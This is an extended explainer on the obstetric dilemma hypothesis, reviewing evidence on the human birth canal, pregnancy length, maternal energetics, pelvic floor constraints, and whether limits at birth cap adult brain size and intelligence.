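# The obstetric dilemma and the argument that human intelligence stopped at an arbitrary limit

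## What is the obstetric dilemma?

The obstetric dilemma is a hypothesis about why human childbirth is difficult and why human babies are so helpless. It holds that walking upright made the birth canal smaller while the human brain was growing larger, so mothers came to deliver babies with small, immature brains because a more developed head would not have fitted through. The American anthropologist Sherwood Washburn named the problem the "obstetrical dilemma" in 1960, and both forms of the name are still used. The idea became a common lesson in biology classes, according to The New York Times (2023), though some anthropologists now dispute it. Writers on AI risk also cite it as a reason to think that human intelligence stopped at a biological limit that need not apply to machines.

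### The shape of the canal

The pelvis is a ring of bone that the baby has to pass through at birth. The sacrum, the fused lower part of the spine, forms the back of the ring. The two hipbones curve forward from it and meet in front at a joint called the pubic symphysis. In monkeys and apes, the passage is short and almost straight. *The obstetrical dilemma hypothesis* (Haeusler, Grunstra and colleagues, 2021), a long review of the subject, describes it as more an oblique ring than a tube. The passage is generally longer from front to back than from side to side, so the baby can keep the same orientation throughout.

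The human birth canal is a curved tube that changes shape along its length. At the entrance, it is widest from side to side. Lower down, at the midplane, two bony spines project inward from the sides, and the longer dimension runs from front to back. A newborn's head is longer than it is broad, so it usually has to turn as it descends. According to Wells, DeSilva and Stock (2012) in *The Obstetric Dilemma*, the head typically enters facing the mother's side, rotates until the face points toward her back, and emerges that way. A further turn then brings the shoulders through. Monkeys generally emerge facing the mother's belly, and she can help guide them out. The anthropologist Wenda Trevathan has argued that the reversed position of the human baby is an important reason women commonly need help in labour.

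Cephalopelvic fit describes how closely the newborn's head fills the birth canal. The baby makes most of the adjustment during birth. It tucks in its chin to present a smaller diameter, and its skull bones, still separated by soft gaps, let the head change shape under pressure. The mother's bones move very little. Haeusler and colleagues report that the pubic symphysis widens by about 3 millimetres on average in late pregnancy and that the tip of the sacrum can swing back by 2 centimetres at most. Baboons and squirrel monkeys gain much more room from loosened ligaments. The human pelvis may be stiff because walking on two legs requires a stable one.

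### Upright walking came first

Human ancestors were walking upright at least four million years ago, according to *There is an obstetrical dilemma* (Grunstra, Betti and colleagues, 2023). Large brains came much later, within the last two million years according to Wells and colleagues. Encephalization is the evolution of a brain that is large for the size of the body. According to an essay in *Inference*, human brain volume roughly tripled over 2.5 million years, which left humans with a brain about three times as large as expected for a primate of their body size.

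Washburn knew that most of the increase in brain size came after upright walking had already reshaped the pelvis. *Human Evolution and Culture* (Washburn and Howell, 1960), published in the same year as his article on birth, lists skull capacities of 350 to 450 cubic centimetres for chimpanzees, 450 to 550 for the australopithecines (early upright-walking members of the human family) and 1,200 to 1,500 for modern humans.

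Some evidence suggests that birth was already a tight fit before hominin brains grew large. *Obstetrical Constraints and the Origin of Extended Postnatal Brain Maturation* compares 131 modern mothers and babies with recorded deliveries to 20 simulated australopithecine pairs, built from six reconstructions of fossil pelves. The fit was tight in the australopithecines too, despite their small brains, because of the shape of the pelvis, and the paper infers that their infants were already helpless. That result depends on how the fossils are reconstructed and on the head size assumed for the newborn. Dunsworth (2021), in *There is No Evolutionary "Obstetrical Dilemma"*, cites a 2019 reconstruction of another species, *Australopithecus sediba*, in which the birth canal was roomier and the baby may not have had to turn. But if the tight fit does date back to the australopithecines, a large adult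 brain cannot have been its original cause.

### What Washburn wrote, and who wrote it before him

Most of the ideas behind the obstetric dilemma had been published by 1960. Haeusler and colleagues trace them back to Lane, who suggested in 1903 that the size of the mother's pelvis determines the size of the fetus at term, and to Gregory, who in 1928 described the trade-offs that came with an upright posture. The Swiss zoologist Adolf Portmann wrote in 1941 about how undeveloped human newborns are, but doubted that the pelvis alone limits the size of the head, an idea he thought too simple. In 1951 the anthropologist Wilton Krogman published "The Scars of Human Evolution", which blamed difficult births on the combination of a pelvis remodelled for walking and a bigger head.

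The best-known picture came from the primatologist Adolph Schultz, who compared newborn heads with maternal pelvic inlets in several primates in the 1940s. His diagram shows each head as an oval inside a larger oval, the inlet. The human head nearly fills the inlet, while the heads of the great apes have plenty of room. Textbooks of anatomy, midwifery and human evolution still reproduce the diagram. But Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026) redrew it in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, using measurements suited to each species, and found tighter fits than the human one in several other primates.

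Washburn combined these ideas in *Tools and Human Evolution*, a popular article in the September 1960 issue of Scientific American. He was a prominent figure who, Howell recalled in *Sherwood Larned Washburn*, spent almost four decades pressing his colleagues to use comparative and experimental methods. In the article, Washburn mainly argued that tool use by prehuman primates gave rise to *Homo sapiens*, and he discussed birth only briefly. Undark's *Of Evolution, Culture, and the Obstetrical Dilemma* quotes his central claim that walking on two legs reduced the size of the bony birth canal while "the exigencies of tool use selected for larger brains". The solution was "delivery of the fetus at a much earlier stage of development", which meant that a "slow-moving mother" had to hold a "helpless, immature infant" while the men hunted.

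His anatomical reasoning was more specific than most later summaries of it. He illustrated the hipbones of a chimpanzee, an australopithecine and a modern human to show how the ilium, the upper blade, had shortened. A shorter ilium brings the joint between spine and pelvis closer to the hip joint, which suits an upright trunk, but it also makes the birth canal shallower from front to back. Haeusler and colleagues report that in females, after correcting for body size, the human inlet is 93% as wide as a chimpanzee's but only 61% as deep. The depth figure overstates the difference for birth, because the ape inlet is slanted and its full depth matters less to the passing head. At the midplane, the human canal is 85% as deep.

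The anthropologist Karen Rosenberg brought Washburn's term into the research literature in 1992, and researchers turned their attention to the width of the pelvis, on the theory that walking takes less energy with narrow hips. Most experiments since then have measured width. Washburn's own argument was about the front-to-back depth of the birth canal, and few experiments have tested how that depth affects walking.

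### Four claims under one name

Researchers now use "obstetric dilemma" for at least four different statements:

1. The baby's head fits tightly in the mother's birth canal.
2. Upright walking keeps the canal from becoming larger.
3. Human mothers therefore give birth at an earlier stage of the baby's development than other primates do.
4. The canal sets a maximum size for the newborn's brain.

The tight fit between the baby's head and the mother's pelvis can be measured, and almost nobody denies it for humans. Haeusler and colleagues attribute about 65% of obstructed labours to a mismatch between head and pelvis, and report estimates that obstructed labour directly causes 8 to 17% of maternal deaths. But measuring the fit does not explain why it stays tight. Washburn's explanation is walking. Grunstra and colleagues defend an obstetric dilemma "in a wider sense", in which other pressures,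 such as the need for a pelvic floor strong enough to support the organs above it, also favour a small canal. Someone can accept that version without believing that narrow hips save energy.

The step from a small canal to early birth needs an argument of its own. A limit on head size could be perfectly real and never come into play, if something else, such as the mother's supply of energy, ended pregnancy first. Dunsworth, an anthropologist at the University of Rhode Island and a persistent critic of the hypothesis, accepts that the fit is tight and denies that it shaped the length of pregnancy. She also complains that authors who use the term loosely, as a synonym for difficult birth, tend to bring the claim about early birth in with it. The papers by Dunsworth and by Grunstra and colleagues have flatly opposite titles, yet a good part of the distance between them comes from which claim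 each takes the name to cover. Where they really collide is over whether opposing pressures have held the canal small. (Haeusler and colleagues include one more idea, that the differences between male and female pelves evolved in response to the same conflict, which Rosenberg had added as a second solution.)

The fourth claim is that the birth canal limits the size of the brain at birth. In Washburn's solution, as Torres-Tamayo and colleagues summarise it, a larger share of brain growth takes place after birth, so the head stays small enough to pass through the canal. This works only if the canal does not limit the size of the adult brain, and Washburn did not propose that it does.

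Suppose the birth canal admits a newborn brain only up to a certain size. If that brain is 40% of its adult size, as in chimpanzees, the adult brain will be 2.5 times as large as the newborn's. If it is 28%, the adult brain will be about 3.6 times as large. A species that moved from the first pattern to the second could enlarge its adult brain by more than 40% without widening the canal. Its infants would be helpless for longer, which would burden both them and whoever has to carry them.

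The human figures fit that pattern. Haeusler and colleagues put the newborn's brain at 27 to 29% of adult size, compared with about 40% in chimpanzees. *Take it to the limit*, a paper on energy and the timing of birth, gives 28% for humans and an average of 43% for other primates. In absolute terms, though, the human newborn's brain is large, nearly the size of an adult chimpanzee's according to Dunsworth. It then keeps growing at roughly its fetal pace for about the first year, whereas in macaques brain growth slows at birth.

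### Are human babies born early?

Washburn did not explain what he meant by an earlier stage of development, and many readers have taken him to mean a shortened pregnancy. Whether human birth is early depends on the yardstick:

| Yardstick | How humans compare |
|---|---|
| Length of pregnancy | Two to three weeks longer than in gorillas and orangutans, five to seven weeks longer than in chimpanzees |
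| Length of pregnancy for the mother's body size | Close to the primate average |
| Length of pregnancy for adult brain size | Short |
| Share of adult brain size reached at birth | Under 30%, against about 40% in chimpanzees |
| Bodily growth and behaviour | About a year behind a newborn ape, by Portmann's estimate |

Human pregnancy looks short relative to the adult brain because the adult brain is so big. This doesn't imply that pregnancy was once longer, and the figures for body size are evidence against that idea. Estimates of how long human pregnancy "ought" to last depend on what is compared. Portmann estimated about 21 months, based on when a human infant matches a newborn ape in growth, movement and behaviour. The evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who helped popularise the idea that babies are born early, proposed 18 to 21 months. Comparing only the share of adult brain size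 reached by birth gives about 16 months, because a human baby takes around seven months after birth to reach the 40% that a chimpanzee has at birth, as Dunsworth explained in SAPIENS, an anthropology magazine.

She also questions why the chimpanzee should set the standard. Capuchin monkeys are born with 50% of their adult brain size and chimpanzees with 40%, but nobody attributes that difference to a tight pelvis, since chimpanzee babies pass through with room to spare. Primates with larger adult brains tend to be born with a smaller share of their adult brain size, and humans continue this trend. Haeusler and colleagues cite a comparison with seven species of monkeys and apes that found the human newborn's brain to be exactly as large as the adult brain would predict, though they also cite an earlier analysis that disagrees. The trend is a strong objection to treating the low human percentage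 as proof of pelvic pressure, but it doesn't rule out that the pelvis helped set that percentage.

Researchers disagree about what to call the helplessness of human newborns. Zoologists call newborns altricial if they are born undeveloped, like rat pups with their eyes and ears still closed, and precocial if they are born well developed, like foals. Primates are precocial. Portmann introduced the term "secondary altriciality" for humans' partial return to a helplessness that primates had lost. Dunsworth rejects the label because human babies are born with open eyes and ears, and after the peak in the rate of brain growth, as precocial mammals are. Haeusler and colleagues reply that evolution seldom reverses a complex trait exactly, and that human newborns still have the least developed movement and senses of any newborn primate. They concede that the difference is one of degree. Bush babies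 begin to walk within hours and macaques within days, while chimpanzees and gorillas need about 20 weeks and humans about 40.

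## Does the pelvis or the mother's metabolism limit brain size at birth?

If a narrow pelvis had forced babies to be born early, human pregnancies would be short for a primate, and women with wider hips would use more energy to walk. *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality* (Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues, 2012) checked both predictions and concluded that both failed. It proposed that pregnancy ends because of limits on the mother's energy supply instead. Much of the later research responds to that paper, and some of it weakens the metabolic explanation as much as the paper weakened Washburn's pelvic one.

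### The case against the pelvis

Dunsworth and colleagues compared 21 primate species, including humans, and adjusted for the mother's body mass because bigger mothers have more energy to give. Human pregnancy was 37 days longer than expected for a primate of that size. Only orangutans had a longer pregnancy for their size. Human newborns are also large, with brains 47% bigger than those of newborn gorillas and bodies twice as heavy. Human mothers therefore seem to invest more in the fetus before birth than other apes do.

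The figure of 37 days is somewhat uncertain, because body mass accounts for only a little over half of the variation in pregnancy length among those species, and other estimates put humans close to the primate average. But even Grunstra and colleagues agree that human pregnancy did not evolve to be shorter so that the baby's head could fit through the pelvis.

The prediction about walking rests on a simple piece of mechanics. When a person stands on one leg, the weight of the body tends to tip the pelvis towards the unsupported side. The hip abductors, muscles on the outside of the hip, pull against it. To keep the pelvis level, the two turning forces have to match:

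muscle force × *r* = load on the hip × *R*

Here *r* is the distance from the hip joint at which the muscles pull, and *R* is the distance from the joint at which the load acts. The traditional model sets *R* at half the distance between the two hip joints. In this model, wider hips increase *R*, so the muscles pull harder and use more energy at every step.

Anna Warrener measured *R* in 15 men and women as they walked and ran, and took their hip widths from MRI scans. Hip width explained less than 0.1% of the variation in *R*. The traditional model assumes the body is still, but in a moving person the ground also pushes sideways on the foot, and the lower leg speeds up and slows down, which shifts the line of the load. Warrener, Lewton and colleagues (2015) then reported in *A Wider Pelvis Does Not Increase Locomotor Cost in Humans* that hip width also did not predict how much energy people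 used to walk or run, and that women were as efficient as men.

### How much wider would the canal need to be?

Dunsworth and colleagues also asked what it would take to deliver a baby whose brain was as far along as a newborn chimpanzee's, at about 40% of adult size. They put that brain at 640 cubic centimetres, against 350 to 400 for a real newborn, and treated the head as a sphere. A sphere of volume *V* has a diameter of ∛(6*V*/π), which gives these figures for the brain alone:

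| Newborn brain | Volume | Diameter as a sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Typical newborn | 375 cc | 8.9 cm |
| 40% of a 1,350 cc adult brain | 540 cc | 10.1 cm |
| 40% of a 1,600 cc adult brain | 640 cc | 10.7 cm |

Volume grows with the cube of the diameter, so a sphere about 20% wider holds about 70% more brain. Dunsworth and colleagues estimated that the larger head, including membranes, skull and skin, would be 11 to 12 centimetres in diameter. Because a typical newborn head is about 9 centimetres, they concluded that the pelvic inlet would need to grow by less than 3 centimetres, which is within the range found among women today.

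Their estimate is probably too high, and correcting it helps their argument. A bare sphere of 375 cc already measures about 9 centimetres across, so they seem to have added the skull and skin to the larger head only. With the same layers on both, the difference is about 1.8 centimetres. The 640 cc figure is also high, because it implies an adult brain of 1,600 cc, which is above the human average. With an adult brain of 1,350 cc, the difference falls to about 1.2 centimetres.

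The claim that those centimetres would come at "no cost" is weaker. A sphere needs room in every direction, but Warrener's experiment examined the distance between the hip joints, not the canal's front-to-back depth. The people she measured also differed in hip width by less than 2.5 centimetres. Some women today have an inlet 3 centimetres wider than average, but we can't infer from them what would happen if the average rose by that much, because the widest pelves would then be well beyond any yet measured.

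### The energy ceiling

Dunsworth and colleagues proposed that the mother's metabolism, rather than the pelvis, limits the length of pregnancy. Under their EGG hypothesis, short for "energetics of gestation and growth", birth comes when the fetus needs more energy than the mother can supply. The hypothesis extends earlier work by Peter Ellison, a co-author, who argued that labour begins at this point.

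Physiologists express this capacity as a multiple of basal metabolic rate (BMR), the rate at which a body uses energy at complete rest. Most people cannot sustain more than about 2.0 to 2.5 times BMR, although Tour de France cyclists approach 4 to 5 times. Pregnant women reach about twice their pre-pregnancy BMR by the sixth month, and according to Dunsworth and colleagues, their energy use then levels off. The fetus's energy needs keep rising. Extending pregnancy by a month would probably take the mother past 2.1 times BMR, which Dunsworth and colleagues regarded as more than she could sustain. After birth, the baby grows more slowly, and the energy it needs from her rises more gradually.

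The levelling off came from one study of 12 British women. Before pregnancy, their basal metabolic rate (BMR), the energy they used at rest, averaged 1,446 kilocalories a day. During pregnancy, their total needs, including the energy stored in new tissue, appeared to reach a ceiling at about twice that rate. They needed 2,834 kilocalories a day at 24 weeks (1.96 times BMR), 2,891 at 30 weeks (2.00 times) and 2,903 at 36 weeks (2.01 times).

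*Take it to the limit*, by Cordey, Webb and Haeusler, pooled 12 studies covering 303 women in eight countries and found little evidence of the ceiling. On average, energy use kept rising until the end of pregnancy. It exceeded 2.1 times BMR in a third of the studies and reached 2.39 in a group of Swedish women at 36 weeks. Low energy use did not delay birth, either. Women in one American study stayed below 1.9 times BMR and delivered at a normal 39.1 weeks on average, though Cordey and colleagues had to estimate that group's pre-pregnancy figures.

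They also calculated how large a fetus would have to be for its mother to reach the proposed limit. Its energy needs would have to rise from 383 kilocalories a day at 36 weeks to about 750 at 40 weeks, which implies a baby of about 4.9 kilograms. The average newborn in these studies weighed 3.35 kilograms. If the limit were 2.5 times BMR, a figure other researchers extrapolated from endurance sports, the baby would have to weigh 6.9 kilograms. Mothers can also carry twins, and breastfeeding takes more energy than pregnancy does.

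The pooled data are rough because the methods of measurement varied and some groups were tiny. One had only six Gambian women, whom the researchers compared with different women who were not pregnant. Haeusler also led the long review that defends Washburn's hypothesis, and so is not neutral. But the EGG hypothesis requires a metabolic ceiling at a particular level to explain why birth comes at nine months, and most of these studies show no ceiling, although study averages cannot exclude a limit that differs from woman to woman. Energy may well influence how large a fetus grows without determining when it is born.

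The two explanations can both be true. Grunstra, Zachos and colleagues pointed out in *Humans as inverted bats* (2019) that an energy limit would explain how the timing of birth comes about, while the pelvic hypotheses try to explain why evolution left the birth canal so small. Some evidence also suggests that pelvic size and metabolism vary together. For *Organ Size and Metabolic Rate Co-Vary with Dimensions of the Obstetric Pelvis* (2026), Wells, Bezerra and colleagues scanned 68 young women of South Asian ancestry in Britain, none of whom had given birth. Those with heavier organs and higher resting energy use tended to have larger pelves. The link weakened considerably after the researchers allowed for height, so much of it may arise simply because taller women are bigger all over.

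### What keeps the canal narrow?

Dunsworth and colleagues recognized that if a wider pelvis had no disadvantages, it should have evolved and made birth easier than it is. They suggested several reasons why this didn't happen. A larger pelvis might need a larger body, which the food supply might not support. Wide hips might reduce speed or stability, raise the risk of injury, or weaken the support for the organs above. The tight fit might also be recent, because modern diets produce bigger babies. Several of these explanations would restore a trade-off between easier birth and some disadvantage of a larger pelvis other than the energy needed for walking.

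Grunstra and colleagues doubt that wide hips add nothing to the energy used in walking. Warrener's volunteers were young recreational runners, and people whose hips made running difficult were unlikely to be among them. When Haeusler's team reanalysed her data, energy use rose weakly with hip width in women. Kramer and Sylvester's *Hip width and metabolic energy expenditure of abductor muscles* (2023) used a computer model of the muscles and found that hip width did not predict how much energy the abductors used. Grunstra and colleagues reanalysed the data and, across 348 trials by 23 women, found a relationship after leaving out one woman with a very small pelvis. Correcting for body mass, height and speed cut the slope to about a third of its original value, though it stayed statistically significant (*p* = 0.017). This result covers only the abductors, not the whole body.

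Stansfield, Egner and colleagues (2026), in *Did energy costs of walking limit the evolution of a larger human birth canal?*, may have explained why the two sides kept getting different answers. They changed one dimension of a simulated body at a time, beyond the range of living people, and used a program to predict how it would walk. A wider pelvis made the abductors work harder, as the traditional model predicts, but other muscles worked less. As a result, changing the width by 20% changed the total energy used in walking by only about 1%. Leg length had two and a half times as much effect. Selection can act on small differences in energy use, but 1% seems minor compared with the danger of dying in labour. Stansfield suggested in a University of Vienna announcement that the abductors might tire sooner over the long distances human ancestors travelled. Walking would then still have a role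 in limiting pelvic width, but this needs a direct test.

The pelvic floor is a better candidate for what keeps the birth canal small. This sheet of muscle and connective tissue closes the bottom of the pelvis. In an upright animal it has to support the organs and, during pregnancy, the fetus, which is harder when the opening is larger. Fischer and Stansfield (2026), in *Human evolution and the obstetrical dilemma*, bring together clinical and modelling evidence that wider birth canals go with more incontinence and prolapse (organs slipping down). According to Grunstra and colleagues, the association also appears in younger women and in women who have never given birth, so damage during delivery cannot account for all of it. They add that canal size is only a minor risk factor. Still, these conditions would have been far more dangerous before modern medicine, so even a modest effect would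 favour a smaller canal.

Genetic data also support this view. In 2025, Xu and colleagues published a large study using the UK Biobank, a British database of health records, scans and DNA. According to Wells and colleagues' summary, inherited differences accounted for 25 to 40% of the variation in birth canal dimensions, so selection could act on them. Narrower canals were associated with more obstructed labour and emergency Caesareans, but fewer pelvic floor disorders. Wider canals were associated with slower walking and more osteoarthritis of the hip. This is the clearest evidence so far that both narrow and wide canals have disadvantages, including one that affects walking. However, walking more slowly is not the same as using more energy to walk, and associations among living Britons are only indirect evidence of what shaped the pelvis hundreds of thousands of years ago.

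### Why some births would still go wrong

The "cliff-edge" model, which Mitteroecker and colleagues published in 2016, shows how even a mild disadvantage of large birth canals could offset deaths in childbirth. Bigger newborns survive better, and smaller canals give better support, so reproductive success rises gradually as the fit gets tighter. Once the head no longer fits, success drops sharply without surgery. Because sizes vary and evolution can only shift the average, even the best average leaves some babies with heads too large for their mothers' canals.

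Suppose the tightness of fit between baby and pelvis follows a bell curve, and every birth past a certain edge fails. Suppose also that, up to the edge, each standard deviation of extra tightness adds 5% of the reproductive success at the edge. The population then has the most surviving offspring when its average tightness is about two standard deviations short of the edge, and about 2% of births fail. If the benefit is 2% instead of 5%, the failure rate falls to about 0.7%. It reaches zero only if a tighter fit has no benefit.

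*Humans are not unique* (Grunstra 2026) explains that the model also predicts that Caesarean sections will increase the share of babies too large for the canal over the generations. Surgery saves mothers and babies who would have died, and they can pass on the large heads or narrow canals that caused the trouble. The rising number of Caesareans does not test this prediction, because rates also depend on wealth, doctors' fear of lawsuits and financial incentives. Grunstra and colleagues acknowledge that the cliff-edge argument rests on a model and not on direct observation. The model shows that persistent obstructed labour is compatible with a weak pressure for a small canal, but it doesn't identify what that pressure is.

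### Neanderthals and other mammals

Neanderthal fossils can help separate the demands of birth from those of walking, because Neanderthals walked upright and had large-brained babies but had differently shaped pelves from ours. In *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion*, Zollikofer, Ponce de León and colleagues (2026) digitally rebuilt two unusually complete Neanderthal pelves, one from an infant in Syria and one from a young woman in Spain. They compared the woman's pelvis with those of two other adult Neanderthals and 112 modern adults. The species differed in features that affect walking, including the angle of the hip socket and the leverage of several muscles, but the size of the birth canal differed between the sexes in much the same way in both. The researchers infer that for at least several hundred thousand years the main conflict has been between the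 demands of birth and those of the pelvic floor, and that walking has played a smaller role.

The same paper undercuts much of the argument about hip width. For a given size of pelvis, women's hip joints are no farther apart than men's. Women have a roomier canal partly because the heads of their thigh bones are smaller and part of the hipbone is thinner. A wider canal therefore does not require hip joints that are farther apart, and years of experiments on that distance may have measured the wrong thing. The case for the pelvic floor is less secure. Bones do not preserve it, so the researchers inferred its role partly by elimination, and they had only two adult Neanderthal females to study.

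Among primates, how tightly a newborn's head fits the mother's pelvis is a poor guide to how dangerous birth will be. Torres-Tamayo and colleagues measured pelves and newborn heads in 29 species. Humans have the tightest fit of any ape, with an unusually large head and small inlet for an ape of their size, as Washburn's account would predict. But smaller primates generally have tighter fits than larger ones. In squirrel monkeys and cotton-top tamarins, the newborn's head covers nearly twice the area of the inlet. Squirrel monkeys can still give birth because the mother's ligaments loosen, which doubles the size of the inlet, and because a baby that comes face first presents a smaller area. Japanese macaques also have a fairly tight fit, yet 27 years of records from one population include no deaths linked to birth.

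Other mammals have difficult births too. Grunstra's 2026 review found records of them in 16 of the 19 orders of placental mammals, including records from the wild in eight. In one well-studied colony of northern fur seals, difficult birth caused 16% of adult female deaths during the breeding season. A similar share of women's deaths in three hunter-gatherer societies without obstetric surgery, 10 to 15%, was related to pregnancy or birth, though that includes causes other than difficult birth. Even whales and sea cows, which have no complete bony pelvis, have obstructed births. In many other mammals the usual cause is a fetus lying in the wrong position, whereas in humans the baby's head is prone to being too big to fit through. The difficulty of human birth is therefore not, by itself, evidence for Washburn's explanation, though walking upright may still have contributed to it.

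### Which claims survive?

The evidence still supports a tight fit between the baby's head and the birth canal, but not the idea that this is unique to humans. The claim that upright walking keeps the canal small holds only in an altered form. Wider hips seem to add too little to the energy used in walking to explain the canal's size. There is better evidence that the canal stays small because an upright body needs to support its organs. The roles of muscle fatigue and the canal's depth remain open questions.

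The claim that humans are born early is wrong if it refers to the length of pregnancy. The birth canal may still have helped keep the brain small at birth relative to its adult size, and nobody has proven that the mother's metabolism set the limit instead.

The birth canal does set a maximum for the newborn's brain in an individual mother without access to surgery, because some heads will not fit through. The claim is much weaker for a species over many generations, because the canal can evolve too. According to the sphere calculation, a newborn brain as developed as a newborn chimpanzee's would need a canal only one or two centimetres wider. Nobody has yet worked out how much prolapse, fatigue and injury the extra width would cause, so there is good evidence for a trade-off but none for a fixed maximum.

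## Does a limit at birth also limit adult intelligence?

Even a birth canal that could never widen would not by itself limit human intelligence. The size of a newborn's brain does not fully determine its adult size, and adult brain size does not fully determine how well a person can think.

### Growing a brain after birth

*Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain* gives typical human brain volumes of 400 cubic centimetres at birth and 1,350 in adulthood, compared with 145 and 385 for chimpanzees. The human brain grows by about 950 cubic centimetres after birth, and the chimpanzee brain by about 240. The human brain is close to its adult size by around age six, when the first permanent molars come through.

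Brain size at birth still affects adult brain size. A human newborn's brain is 2.8 times as large as a newborn chimpanzee's, and if it then grew only in the same proportion as a chimpanzee's, the adult brain would reach about 1,060 cubic centimetres. Most of the difference between adult human and chimpanzee brains therefore comes from the difference at birth, and extra growth afterwards adds the last 290 cubic centimetres. But these figures also mean that newborn brain size changed as the human brain evolved, and that growth after birth could change too.

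Gómez-Robles, Nicolaou and colleagues (2023) compared 140 species of placental mammals in *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context*. They estimated how much each trait had changed along each branch of the family tree, relative to the change expected without selection. The share of adult brain size present at birth fell faster in the human line than in any other. Yet newborn brain size and the length of pregnancy both rose slightly after the human and chimpanzee lines split. The share fell because the adult brain became larger than the usual primate pattern predicts. A birth canal that limited newborn brain size while adult brains kept growing could produce this result, but so could a canal that had no effect.

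A small brain at birth could still limit the adult brain indirectly, because it has to catch up by growing faster or for longer while somebody feeds and carries the child. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* (Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues, 2025) describes a "gray ceiling" on adult brain size that results from this burden and does not depend on the pelvis. Primates with bigger brains mature later and leave longer gaps between births, so beyond a certain brain size, mothers who raise their young alone cannot have enough offspring to keep the population going. The threshold is estimated at about 665 cubic centimetres, though the exact figure is uncertain because it is extrapolated from living primates. Brains average between 326 and 434 cubic centimetres in female great apes and 1,213 in women. On this account, a change in behaviour was enough to raise the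 ceiling in humans: other members of the group helped with food and childcare, so mothers could wean early and become pregnant again sooner.

Could evolution have made more room through even earlier births? Burkart and colleagues point to Danish records of 227,403 men who took intelligence tests at about 18. Men born more prematurely tended to score lower, even after adjustments for birth weight, malformations and family background. But premature birth today often comes with medical complications, and babies have not adapted to it. The records are evidence that very early birth is harmful, but they can't show how its effects might have changed as babies evolved over many generations.

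### How a tight canal could have raised intelligence

Piantadosi and Kidd (2016), in *Extraordinary intelligence and the care of infants*, proposed that the limit at birth favors higher adult intelligence instead of capping it. In their account, large brains force babies to be born early, which makes them helpless, and helpless babies survive better with clever parents. Clever parents have large brains, so their babies have to be born earlier still, which favors even cleverer parents.

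In their model, each individual has an adult head radius *R*, an age at birth *T* (counted from conception) and a level of intelligence. The head grows along an S-shaped curve:

head radius at age *x* = *R* × exp(−*b* × exp(−*cx*))

Piantadosi and Kidd fitted *b* and *c* to World Health Organization measurements of infants' heads. A child then has to survive both birth and childhood:

chance of surviving birth = 1 / (1 + exp(*h* − *V*))

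chance of surviving childhood = exp(−*M* × *γ* / *I*)

Here *h* is the radius of the head at birth and *V* is the size limit, set at 5.48 centimetres. *M* is the time from birth until the head reaches 99% of its adult size, *I* is the parents' intelligence, and *γ* sets how dangerous childhood is. Doubling the parents' intelligence halves the rate at which children die, so a child with a 50% chance of surviving childhood would have a 71% chance instead. Being born earlier makes birth safer but lengthens *M*, which makes childhood more dangerous.

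The simulations followed populations of 1,000 for 100 generations, with mutations that usually changed brain size and intelligence together. Populations that started with late births tended to evolve smaller brains and even later births, while those that started with large enough brains and early enough births evolved ever larger brains and ever earlier births. In this model, a narrow birth canal helps to drive intelligence up, because a roomier one would let babies stay in the womb until they were easier to look after. A limit on the mother's energy, as in the EGG hypothesis, would have the same effect as a limit set by the pelvis.

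The simulation shows that a runaway process is possible, and Piantadosi and Kidd claim no more than that. Its numbers are unrealistic. For instance, a baby with a typical human head has only a 50% chance of surviving birth, because the formula gives exactly one half when *h* equals *V*. The results are also sensitive to the chosen settings. A more serious problem is that the runaway process requires pregnancies to get shorter, while Gómez-Robles and colleagues found that they had probably become slightly longer. Human babies are less developed at birth than other newborn apes mainly because a larger brain takes longer to develop. Gómez-Robles and colleagues estimate that a pregnancy of 10.7 months would bring a human baby to the same stage of brain development as other newborn apes.

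Burkart and colleagues also argue that helpless babies could not have evolved before shared care. If mothers had no help, babies too demanding for one parent would have been an evolutionary dead end. The cycle could therefore have started only after shared care began.

Piantadosi and Kidd tested one prediction of their theory, that primates with more helpless infants should be more intelligent. They used weaning age as a stand-in for helplessness and compared it with scores from a meta-analysis of primate performance on cognitive tasks. Across 23 genera (groups of closely related species), later weaning was associated with higher scores (Kendall's τ = 0.62, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly). The correlation remained after they accounted for the genera's shared ancestry, and it was fairly robust when they controlled for other traits one at a time, such as brain size, body mass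 and the newborn's size.

The test has several weaknesses:

- Weaning age is a poor measure of helplessness at birth. Humans have unusually helpless newborns but wean them early for an ape.
- The comparison left out humans, the species whose intelligence the theory is meant to explain.
- Piantadosi and Kidd used one-tailed significance tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction. With the usual two-tailed tests, weaning age would miss the 5% level in five of their 18 analyses with a control variable.
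- A long childhood may itself improve adult ability, because it leaves more time to learn. The correlation would then appear even if helpless infants had never selected for clever parents.

The theory remains a plausible conjecture, but it shows that a limit at birth need not limit adult intelligence and could even have raised it.

### Brain size and ability

Among living people, brain size predicts intelligence only weakly. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022), the largest meta-analysis, combined 194 samples totalling more than 26,000 participants. In healthy people, the correlation between brain volume and full-scale IQ scores was 0.24, so brain volume accounted for about 6% of the variation in scores. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would be expected to score 3.6 points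 above average.

Pietschnig and colleagues reran the analysis with many defensible choices of data and method, and the correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. They think 0.24 is probably somewhat too high, because published studies reported stronger correlations than unpublished data and estimates have shrunk over the years. Large single samples give similar figures. *Brain maps of general cognitive functioning* (Moodie, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) cites a correlation of 0.275 in 18,363 people, and *Inferring neurocognition using artificial intelligence on brain MRIs* reports one of 0.19 in 13,608 adults.

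The tripling of brain size during human evolution may still have raised intelligence substantially. Living people's brains differ much less from one another than they do from an australopithecine's, and a trait can have a large effect across species while explaining little of the variation within one. But the weak correlation means that evolution could also raise ability without making the head bigger.

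Comparisons with other large-brained animals suggest the same conclusion. A sperm whale's brain weighs more than seven kilograms, about five times as much as a human's. Brain mass can be misleading because large animals often have large, widely spaced neurons, so researchers also count neurons. An African elephant has about 257 billion, more than twice the human total, but only around 5 billion of them are in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that is central to reasoning. Estimates for the human cortex range from 15 to 20 billion.

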